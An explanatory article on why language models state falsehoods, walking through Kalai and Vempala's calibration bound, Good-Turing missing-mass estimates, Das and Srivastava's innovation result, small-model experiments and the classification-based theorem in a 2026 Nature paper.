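# Why language models state falsehoods: the mathematical explanations and how a non-specialist can judge them

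## What is a hallucination, and what can a theorem say about it?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a falsehood a hallucination when it is plausible and carries no sign of doubt. Since 2024, several research groups have published theorems about these errors. Some explain where the errors come from, and people cite others as proof that the errors will never go away.

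*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, opens with an example. In November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, since the initials are those of the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said "I don't know" or asked where the letters came from.

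### Probabilities over text

In everyday speech a language model is a thing one chats with. The technical meaning is narrower. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define it as a system that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the system draws one of these words at random, in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This is sampling. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

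When the multiplication continues to the end of each text, every possible text receives a probability. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) therefore define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols. In their simplest example, the alphabet has one letter. The empty string has probability 1/2, "a" has 1/4, "aa" has 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. This fully qualifies as a language model, since the definition doesn't require strings to be true or even meaningful.

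To separate truth from falsehood, Kalai and colleagues divide the set of plausible texts into valid ones and errors. A model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors. Suppose that, for the PGGB question, a model puts 0.2 on the right name and 0.1 on "I don't know", and spreads the remaining 0.7 thinly over a few hundred invented names. The right name is the most likely single reply, but sampling will still produce a falsehood seven times in ten, usually a different one each time. The same group's preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result. When asked for the first author's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it.

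The 0.2 measures how likely a piece of text is. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, warn against reading it as the probability that the name is correct, because people do not mention things in proportion to how common they are in the world. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green. A likely reason is that writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

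### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, and after each miss, training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. Post-training is everything after that. Jurafsky and Martin list three parts: training on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of responses of which people or another model preferred one, and on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics.

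Pretraining and post-training have different targets, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show why. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a system trained to match the record will answer "heads" in 60% of cases and "tails" in 40%, and its guesses about fresh tosses will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A system trained to be right should always answer "heads", which will be right 60% of the time. Pretraining pushes towards matching the record, a property related to what statisticians call calibration, while post-training pushes towards the highest-scoring response. So when someone cites a theorem about "language models", it helps to check whether the proof concerns base models or the finished assistants that people use.

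An assistant can also abstain, which means giving a response such as "I don't know" that asserts nothing about the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, shows how much this option matters by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The two models gave nearly the same share of correct answers, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

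A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues point out in their preprint. Neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free text. Both are useless, and both fail at the basic task of pretraining, which is to approximate the patterns of language in general. But both are formally language models, so the claim "every language model must hallucinate" is false, provided that "I don't know" does not count as an error. A true theorem of this kind must add either a condition that excludes these two programs or a definition under which they fail.

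### False compared with what?

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces the word "hallucination" to psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus. It also reports a philosophical objection to using the word for language models, which is that a model doesn't misperceive anything but produces text without regard to whether it is true. The term remains in common use anyway, and the question of which errors it covers is harder to settle.

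Researchers commonly call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. PGGB is an extrinsic case. As an intrinsic example, Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contains the answer, which is one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7.

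Definitions of hallucination conflict when the prompt or the training data disagrees with the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the user supplies a text saying that Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines hallucination only by whether an answer is consistent with the prompt and the training data. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is a hallucination even though it is true. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by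 language models", which would make the Tokyo answer a hallucination but not the Paris one.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest could treat "I am not sure, but maybe 1998" the same as a flat "1998". When the team surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that expressed uncertainty should be distinguished from hallucination, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. Because definitions differ, comparing scores across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains.

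Even an agreed definition may not give a clear yes or no. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues cite van Deemter's *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) on one obstacle, that an answer can contain several vague claims at once. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) adds that errors differ in severity. A count of hallucinations treats two errors alike even if a summary of a medical consultation wrongly records in one case that the patient was vomiting, which may lead to the wrong care, and in the other that the patient's wife was, which probably has no effect.

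To prove anything about hallucination, theorists have to define it precisely or state their result in a way that allows for different definitions. Kalai and colleagues prove their result for any division of plausible texts into valid ones and errors, much as a theory of sorting photographs into cats and dogs need not decide where to put a photograph that contains both. This is legitimate and makes the result general, but the theorem applies to hallucination only to the extent that the reader's own notion of an error fits such a division. Other theorists build in a specific definition, sometimes one far from ordinary usage. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) sensibly proposes that anyone claiming a hallucination should first name the reference world, the part of it that the model could see, and the source that takes precedence when sources conflict.

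### What a theorem rules out

A theorem is a conclusion proved from definitions and assumptions. For example, a theatre cloakroom has 100 hooks, and 120 people each hand in a coat. If we define a coat as "hung" when it has a hook to itself, and assume that the attendant accepts every coat and has no other hooks, then at least 20 coats will not be hung, however skilful the attendant is.

The figure of 20 is a lower bound, which means that at least 20 coats will go unhung. A careless attendant may leave 50 on the floor, and the theorem remains true because it doesn't predict the actual number. Stated as an impossibility result, the same fact is that no attendant can hang all 120 coats.

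With 80 coats and 100 hooks, the formula "coats minus hooks" gives minus 20. It is true that at least minus 20 coats are on the floor, but nobody learns anything from that. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous. Theorems about language models can also give vacuous bounds. Kalai and colleagues describe one of their own bounds as uninformative for the capitals of countries, which appear many times in training text.

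Getting all the coats hung requires changing the definitions or the assumptions, because attacking the proof won't help. The theatre could buy 20 more hooks, or count two coats on one hook as hung. The attendant could also turn 20 people away, which would keep every coat off the floor but leave those people unserved. This corresponds to abstention, where a model declines to answer.

Two opposed statements about hallucination can therefore both have mathematics behind them. OpenAI writes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) cites 2024 papers by Xu and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues as having demonstrated that nobody can eradicate hallucinations entirely. The proofs may all be correct, so before asking which side made a mistake, one should check what each side counts as an error and whether it allows a model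 to decline to answer.

### One bad question, or many?

"No model answers every question correctly" is a worst-case claim, so it is true as long as every model gets at least one question wrong. It applies equally to a model that errs on one question in a million and a model that errs on three in four. The claim gives no information about how often a model errs, which is what matters most to most users.

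A claim about an average describes how often errors occur across a particular population of questions, which must be stated. The 75% error rate of o4-mini was measured on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and does not carry over to the questions people ordinarily ask. Worst-case results are still useful when someone is deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail, because that person may find them even if they are rare.

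Word order also matters. "For every model, there is a question it gets wrong" is a much weaker claim than "there is a question that every model gets wrong", just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is the mother of everyone. Suppose three models answer three questions, and model A fails only on question 1, model B only on question 2, and model C only on question 3. Every model gets a question wrong, yet a user who puts each question to all three and takes the majority answer gets everything right. If all the models failed on the same question, consulting a second or third model wouldn't help with that question.

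No question with a fixed, short answer can defeat every possible model, because a trivial program that always prints that answer gets it right. So a theorem in which every model gets the same such question wrong must restrict the models it covers, for instance to those that learned from a particular body of text. Other theorems show that every model gets some question wrong, but the question may differ from model to model. If engineers fix a model's error on that question, the result is a new model and, by the theorem, it gets another question wrong. This remains true however many times they repair it, but the theorem alone doesn't establish whether the errors stay common or become too rare for anyone to notice.

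Researchers have proposed limits of five kinds:

- Missing data: the training text contains some facts once or not at all, and no pattern allows a model to work them out. (Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has left out, the so-called missing mass.)
- The demand for breadth: a model that has to cover the full range of valid statements, and not merely a safe few, will produce invalid ones too.
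- Uncomputable questions: for some families of questions, no computer program gives the right answer to every member.
- Too little computing time: a model does a limited amount of work for each answer, and some questions need more.
- Too little memory: a model has a finite number of internal values in which to store facts, and there may be more facts than fit.

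## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

A model that learns from the internet will repeat some of the many false statements there. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that is well calibrated, in a special sense of the word, will still produce falsehoods when all its training text is true. The rate of these falsehoods can be estimated from the training data. The proof assumes an idealised setting in which each training document contains at most one fact, nothing changes over time, and the model writes without a prompt. The paper appeared in 2024 at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science.

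Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if nobody can work it out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. By contrast, a model can get a systematic fact such as 572 < 120,523 right without having seen it, by learning the rule for comparing numbers. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns only arbitrary facts.

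The lunch sentence also shows how good prediction can lead to falsehoods. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because that is a likely next word. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will make up nearly all of the lunches. Pretraining rewards good prediction, and the next batch of text will contain lunches that the last batch did not, so a good predictor must assign some probability to lunches it hasn't seen.

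### How much did the data leave out?

How much probability the model must reserve for unseen items depends on how often fresh text brings up something new. The missing mass is the probability that the next item from a source is one that hasn't appeared in the sample so far. It can be estimated from the sample itself. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the size of the sample.

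Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eighty mentions give one celebrity's birthday, and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different person. The estimate is 20/100, so about one in five further mentions should concern somebody new. To see why, remove one mention at random and look for the same person's birthday among the remaining 99. You will find the celebrity's birthday again, but not a birthday that appeared only once. A random mention therefore has a 20% chance of being new compared with the rest, and the next mention from the same source should have about the same chance.

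Kalai and Vempala use error bounds that put an estimate from a million mentions within about 0.006 of the missing mass with 95% confidence, whatever the source. With only 100 mentions, the margin is 0.63, which is too wide to be useful, so the birthday example only makes sense as a scaled-down version of a much larger collection.

For facts in training text, the Good-Turing estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. (Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact estimate.) In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues explain that if "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data", then base models should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% that appear once are a share of the training examples, though it is easy to misread the figure as a share of the different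 birthdays. In the example, 20 of the 21 different birthdays appear once, or 95%, but the singleton rate is 0.20 because there are 100 training examples.

The mistake can also go the other way. If a text gives the birthdays of 20 people once each and of 80 people ten times each, 20% of the birthdays appear once, but they account for only 20 of the 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues define the estimate correctly, as a fraction of training samples. A singleton rate of 20% means that about 20% of the birthday statements a model generates are false, not that the model is wrong about 20% of people.

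Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why facts that appear only once may be common even in a corpus the size of the web. First, developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text. Second, in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. They add that the web is full of things like the minutes of public meetings, whose details nobody repeats, even though most facts that come to mind are well known.

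### Calibration as averaging

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. She can be calibrated without being skilled, for example by forecasting the yearly average every day.

Kalai and Vempala carry the idea over to text. Say that a source produces four statements with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Put the first two in one group and the last two in another, and replace each probability by the average of its group. The result is 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and a model that generates the four statements with these probabilities is calibrated. So is a model that gives 0.25 to each, since it averages over a single group, and so is one that matches the source exactly. In general, a model is calibrated if its probabilities are averages of the true ones over groups of statements that it treats as equally probable. Its miscalibration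 is the amount of probability that one would have to move between statements to make this hold. (To measure it, Kalai and Vempala also group statements whose probabilities are merely close.)

The definition applies to whole statements rather than individual words. Old models that predicted each word from only the previous two had well-calibrated word probabilities, but they mostly wrote gibberish, so falsehoods in their output were hardly a concern.

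By this definition, the program described earlier, which avoids all falsehoods by reciting error-free training text, is miscalibrated. In the birthday example, it gives the celebrity's birthday a probability of 0.80 and each of the 20 other birthdays 0.01. Suppose the source covers millions of obscure people, so the true probability of each of those 20 coming up is close to zero. The program then gives about 0.20 too much in total to the 20 people it has seen, and about 0.20 too little to the obscure people it hasn't. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.20, the same as the missing mass.

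Kalai and Vempala expect real base models to be calibrated in this sense, because pretraining pushes a model towards the probabilities of its source. But they concede that their measure may be infeasible to compute for real text, because there are countless ways to phrase the same fact. As indirect evidence, they reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy better before post-training than after. This fits their account, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, although calibration on an exam is a different property from the one in the theorem.

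### Facts drawn by lottery

The theorem requires three assumptions about the facts, which a raffle can illustrate. Every plausible statement is a ticket, and the true statements are the winning tickets. The training data include some of the winning tickets.

Sparsity means that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. This is a reasonable assumption for statements about what people ate for lunch, since for every meal somebody ate, there are an enormous number they could have eaten but didn't.

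Regular Facts is the assumption that, given the training data, every statement that does not appear in the data is equally likely to be true. Regular Probabilities is the further assumption that all these statements have the same expected frequency in the source of the training text.

The Regular Facts assumption rules out any fact that a reader could infer from others. If the training data contain the sentence about Alexa Wilkins, then she has certainly eaten at Salumeria at some point, while a random statement about a stranger's lunch is almost certainly false, so the two statements aren't equally likely. People who eat the same lunch in the same place every day also break the assumption, because a model can learn the habit. Kalai and Vempala also prove a relaxed version in which the most likely unseen statement may be up to r times as likely as the average one. This version allows mild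 dependence, such as one known lunch ruling out all other lunches for the same person that day. However, the guarantee weakens as r grows, and they note that predictable eaters would make r prohibitively large.

The word "fact" also has an unusual meaning in this theorem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a fact is any statement the source can produce, and a hallucination is any statement it can't. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination, and an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact. Kalai and Vempala adopt this convention to simplify the notation and say they could do without it. Still, the proof doesn't depend on truth in the ordinary sense, so the same bound would apply to a model trained on chronicles of an imaginary kingdom.

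### The bound and why it holds

With these assumptions, Kalai and Vempala prove that

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3R/d − √(6 ln(6/d)/n).

Here n is the number of training statements, R is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and d is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, d is 0.01, so the third term is 300R and the last term is less than 7/√n.

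To see how the proof works, suppose that the missing mass is 0.20, meaning that a fifth of what the source produces is true but absent from the training data. A calibrated model's probabilities are averages of the source's probabilities. Averaging can move only a little probability from unseen statements to seen ones, because there are so many unseen statements and none is much more likely than the rest. A calibrated model therefore also gives unseen statements a total probability of about 0.20. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05, it gives them at least about 0.15.

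The training data give no hint about which of those unseen statements are true, so Kalai and Vempala imagine that the remaining facts are drawn only after training ends. Just as nearly every raffle ticket loses, nearly every unseen statement turns out to be false. Nearly all of the 0.20 probability that the model assigned to such statements therefore goes to falsehoods.

For example, a model might be trained on a million statements about lunches with a singleton rate of 0.20, where each meal could have been any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 places. There is then one true statement for every 999,999 false ones, so 300R is 0.0003. Ignoring the small correction for r, if the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19% of its statements about lunch will be hallucinations.

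Birthdays come out very differently. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so 300R is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound becomes 0.20 − 0.82, which is negative and therefore vacuous. If one accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, the term shrinks to 0.08 and the bound rises to about 0.11. (The later version of the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which adds prompts and abstention, has 2/364 in place of this term, so it works for birthdays.)

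In general, no one can prove a much higher minimum from calibration alone. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that divides a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly among all unseen statements, and the rest evenly among the seen ones. It is a terrible language model, but with high probability it is almost perfectly calibrated, and it never hallucinates at more than the singleton rate.

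The theorem also does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations, chatbots' invented references to books and articles. Most real references appear many times, in other papers, on authors' web pages and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, and they suggest limited memory as one possible cause.

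The paper's title is easy to misread. In the abstract of their first version, Kalai and Vempala called hallucination "necessary" only for calibrated models and only for arbitrary facts. In the 2024 version, they write that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They also acknowledge that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower in the real world, where documents contain many connected facts, than in their idealised one.

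### Would giving up calibration help?

The formula subtracts miscalibration, so in the lunch example it gives no lower bound on hallucination for a model with a miscalibration of 0.20. So perhaps developers could end hallucination by giving up calibration.

Kalai and Vempala describe an absurd model that rarely hallucinates but still scores well in pretraining. With a probability of 99% it writes only the word "yay", and otherwise it writes whatever an ordinary language model would, so it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Pretraining minimises roughly the number of bits needed to encode real text using the model's probabilities. This model needs at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, more bits per document than the ordinary one, which is very little for a long document. A good pretraining score therefore doesn't force a high hallucination rate by itself, and the proof does depend on calibration.

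But miscalibration can also make a model hallucinate more. If a model gives unseen lunches a probability of 0.60 when the source gives them 0.20, its miscalibration is 0.40 and the lower bound on its hallucination rate is −0.20. A rate can't be negative, so the bound rules nothing out, even though the model hallucinates about three times as often as a calibrated one.

Das and Srivastava found a simpler property than calibration that forces hallucination in this framework. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they call the total of that probability the innovation rate. Every model that hallucinates also innovates, because the training data contain only facts and so any falsehood must come from outside them. The converse is nearly true. If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, Regular Facts implies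 that any given unseen statement the model might produce has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true. So with a probability of at least 99.9%, a model that innovates at all has some chance of producing a falsehood. They therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

They also show, with the same numbers and 90% confidence, that at least 99% of the innovation rate consists of falsehoods. A cleverer way of guessing doesn't help, because almost all unseen statements are false and nothing in the data indicates which ones are true. A model that spreads its guesses over many unseen statements will therefore state mostly falsehoods, and one that always makes the same guess will almost certainly have picked a false one.

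This argument does not use calibration. A calibrated model innovates whenever there is any missing mass, which is how Kalai and Vempala's result fits in, but a badly calibrated model that innovates will also hallucinate. In this framework, when the data are incomplete, giving up calibration is therefore necessary to avoid hallucination but not sufficient, because the model also has to move its probability away from unseen claims. Kalai and Vempala treat text without any factual claim as harmless, so the probability can go there, and their theorem does not apply to a model that replaces all its guesses about lunch with "I don't know".

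Outside the framework, a ban on innovation would be far too strict. Probably nobody had ever written down that 17 < 124,398 before Kalai and Vempala used it as an example, and a model that produces such an inequality is innovating and correct. They compare it with an invented book title, which is equally new but worthless. People know that they may make up the inequality but not the title, and Kalai and Vempala think that language models may be able to learn the same distinction. Das and Srivastava add that developers who can check a model's output and retrain it may be able to reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. Both possibilities depend on information that the Regular Facts assumption excludes.

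Das and Srivastava also showed that a larger corpus doesn't remove the problem. Without Regular Probabilities, the original theorem has an error term that grows in proportion to the number of training statements. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, 1,000 training statements are enough to make that theorem's bound uninformative. Das and Srivastava's bound, which is based on the innovation rate, has no such term and doesn't need Regular Probabilities. It implies that almost everything the model says beyond its training text will be false, however much text it has read.

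This result is weaker than it may sound. More text can still reduce the missing mass, and with it the need to innovate. To express their bound in terms of missing mass, Das and Srivastava also have to divide the missing mass by the number of possible facts plus one. For a calibrated model with a missing mass of 0.20 and the numbers above, the original theorem with Regular Probabilities gives a minimum hallucination rate of 0.18 at 90% confidence. The new theorem, without that assumption, gives about 0.0002. With a million possible facts, the minimum would be too small to matter. Das and Srivastava fairly describe this as a qualitative recovery of the earlier conclusion, but it isn't useful for predicting an error rate.

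### Tests on small models

Companies rarely release their chatbots' training data, so outsiders can't count the singletons in it. Researchers have instead tested the theory on small models, using text they chose or made themselves.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran what they describe as the first such test. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in February 2026.) They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 records from the film database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

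As the theory predicts, the hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate. But at a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration accounts for nearly all of the difference. Miao and Kearns report that miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but they used the bound as a qualitative guide and didn't check it strictly. Part of the rise in hallucinations may also have a simpler explanation. A bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can easily join the beginning of one true record to the end of another. A sample with more repetition contains fewer different records, so there are fewer chances for a wrong join.

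They then further trained four real but old and small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated more when the training data had less repetition.

In another experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate at about 28% and changed the model's calibration. They repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each during the last third of training, which made the model overconfident about those examples. In the smaller T5 model, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model's errors when asked for a particular fact stayed at about the same level, although they would have kept falling slowly without the repetition.

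GPT-2 is closer than T5 in design to the models behind ChatGPT. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, whereas in T5 early repetition made no difference to the final rate. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the models. These results support the general idea that miscalibration can lower hallucination, but repetition can raise it too, and the theorem doesn't predict when to repeat examples. Miao and Kearns also warn that repetition may make a model bring up the repeated facts unprompted.

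Das and Srivastava later repeated the simpler kind of experiment, using 10,000 invented biographies and models that predict each item from up to four items before it. Every record a model produced that was not in its training data was false, so the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. They admit that this was to be expected, since the biographies contain no pattern that would allow a model to infer anything.

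For a harder test, they trained similar models on 2,350 short customer reviews and compared the innovation rate with the rate of hallucination found by each of five judges, one human and four language models. The two rates were close for every judge. But the judges only had to decide whether a text could be a review. Small models of this kind often produce incoherent text, which counted as hallucination, while a fluent review with a false claim would have passed. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

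## Is producing true statements harder than recognising them?

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem covers only arbitrary facts and does not account for prompts. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word makes a different kind of mistake. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, Kalai and Vempala later published a result that covers both kinds, first as a preprint in September 2025 and then in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026.

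Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid text with judging whether a finished text is valid. They prove that a model will write many errors if its probabilities are calibrated in a certain weak sense and separate valid texts from errors poorly. Haupt (2025) sums this up as "limits of classification mean limits of generation" in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a talk at Stanford. The result is appealing because statisticians have studied classification mistakes for decades and know a good deal about their causes.

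### The Is-It-Valid problem

As before, the plausible texts divide into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The Is-It-Valid problem is to judge from a text alone whether it is valid. A fair coin toss decides how each text is chosen. If it lands heads, the text is drawn from the source of the training data, which is assumed to produce only valid texts. If it lands tails, the text is drawn from E, with every error equally likely. Blind guessing gives a misclassification rate of 1/2.

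Some errors are easier to recognise than others. Anyone who has learned to spell will catch "Greatings. How kan eye help?", an example from Kalai and colleagues. Checking "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" requires counting. "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is also an error in their example, but no pattern reveals it, so a reader who has never come across his birthday can only guess.

Pretraining doesn't include this test, but a model's probabilities can serve as answers to it. Kalai and colleagues accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise reject it. (1/|E| is the probability that each error would have if the model wrote only errors, all equally often.) This rule is a classifier built for the proof, which doesn't depend on whether the model would give the same verdict if a user asked it "Is this true?"

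### Twice the misclassification rate

Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper states that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a text from E. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the source and the model in the share of their texts that have a model probability above the threshold. If that share is 70% for the source and 75% for the model, δ is 0.05.

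To follow the proof, suppose there are 10 valid texts and 1,000 errors, so the threshold is 0.001. The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text.

Half of the test consists of errors, and there are 1,000 of them, so each comes up with a probability of 1/2,000. The classifier accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/1,000. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

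Valid texts that the classifier rejects need a longer argument, because a model doesn't state a falsehood just by giving a true statement low probability. Suppose that 30% of what the source produces falls below the threshold. These texts are all valid, but the classifier rejects them, which adds 0.15 to the misclassification rate because the source supplies only half of the test. If δ is zero, the model also writes below-threshold texts 30% of the time. But there are only 10 valid texts, and those below the threshold have a probability of at most 0.001 each, so they can account for at most 0.01 of the model's output. At least 0.29 of its output must therefore be errors. This is twice 0.15 minus |V|/|E|, which is 0.01. If δ were 0.05, the model might write below-threshold texts only 25% of the time, and the minimum error rate would drop to 0.24.

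By the theorem, a calibrated model that rarely errs must have probabilities that separate valid texts from errors well. But a model whose probabilities separate them well can still err often. Suppose a model gives someone's correct birthday a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date gets about 0.0014, which is below the threshold of 1/364, or about 0.0027, so the classifier labels every date correctly. Yet the model states a wrong date half the time. In this sense it is harder to produce true statements than to recognise them. The example depends on poor calibration, though. The source always gives the right date and the model gives it only half the time, so δ is 0.5. If both δ and the misclassification rate were zero, the model would make no errors.

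### Why pretraining should make δ small

A small δ is a modest requirement. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing about which texts are true. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate δ by sampling training texts and the model's own texts, then comparing how many in each sample exceed the threshold. This is much easier than measuring miscalibration as the 2024 theorem defines it, but the auditor must know the number of possible errors, which is obvious for birthdays but not for essays.

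Pretraining penalises a model more heavily for real texts to which it assigned lower probabilities. Suppose that above-threshold texts make up 50% of the source but 60% of the model's output. Multiplying the model's above-threshold probabilities by 2/3, then rescaling all its probabilities to total 1, turns the 60% into 50% and lowers the average penalty by about 0.03 bits per text. Kalai and colleagues show that, in general, δ equals the slope of the penalty as this multiplier moves away from 1. Whenever δ is not zero, a slight change to the multiplier in one direction or the other would therefore improve the model's score. Training consists of many slight improvements, so it should end with δ near zero if the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

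The penalty in this argument is the average over fresh text from the source. A model that has memorised a small collection can do very well on its training text and badly on fresh text, and the argument gives no reason to expect a small δ in that case. Removing the last of the miscalibration also lowers the penalty very little. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.10, removing it would lower the penalty by about 0.0003 bits.

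Kalai and colleagues write that finished assistants, by contrast, should be poorly calibrated, because they should not hallucinate. Theorem 1 applies to every language model, including assistants, but it gives a useful minimum only when δ is small.

### Guessing a birthday, or declining to

Theorem 2 extends the result to prompts. The threshold becomes 1 divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt, and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by that smallest number. A single yes-or-no question among the prompts makes the bound uninformative, because such a question has only one wrong answer. But the theorem holds for any collection of prompts, so one can apply it to birthday questions alone.

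One such question is about a person whose birthday is missing from the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and the other 364 are errors. "I don't know" is also a valid response. Suppose first that the source always gives the right date.

A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects everything, including all the valid responses, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or about 0.9945. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.9973.

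A model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 1. The classifier accepts that response and rejects all 365 dates, including the right one, so the misclassification rate is again 1/2. But the model abstains every time and the source never does, which makes δ equal to 1. The bound is 1 − 0.0055 − 1, which is below zero and therefore vacuous, as it should be for a model that makes no errors. (It is also vacuous for a model that always gives the same wrong date, because δ is 1 there too.)

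In a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala gave a rough version of the theorem, "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He then used the example of a model that always abstains to show why the theorem needs its correction terms.

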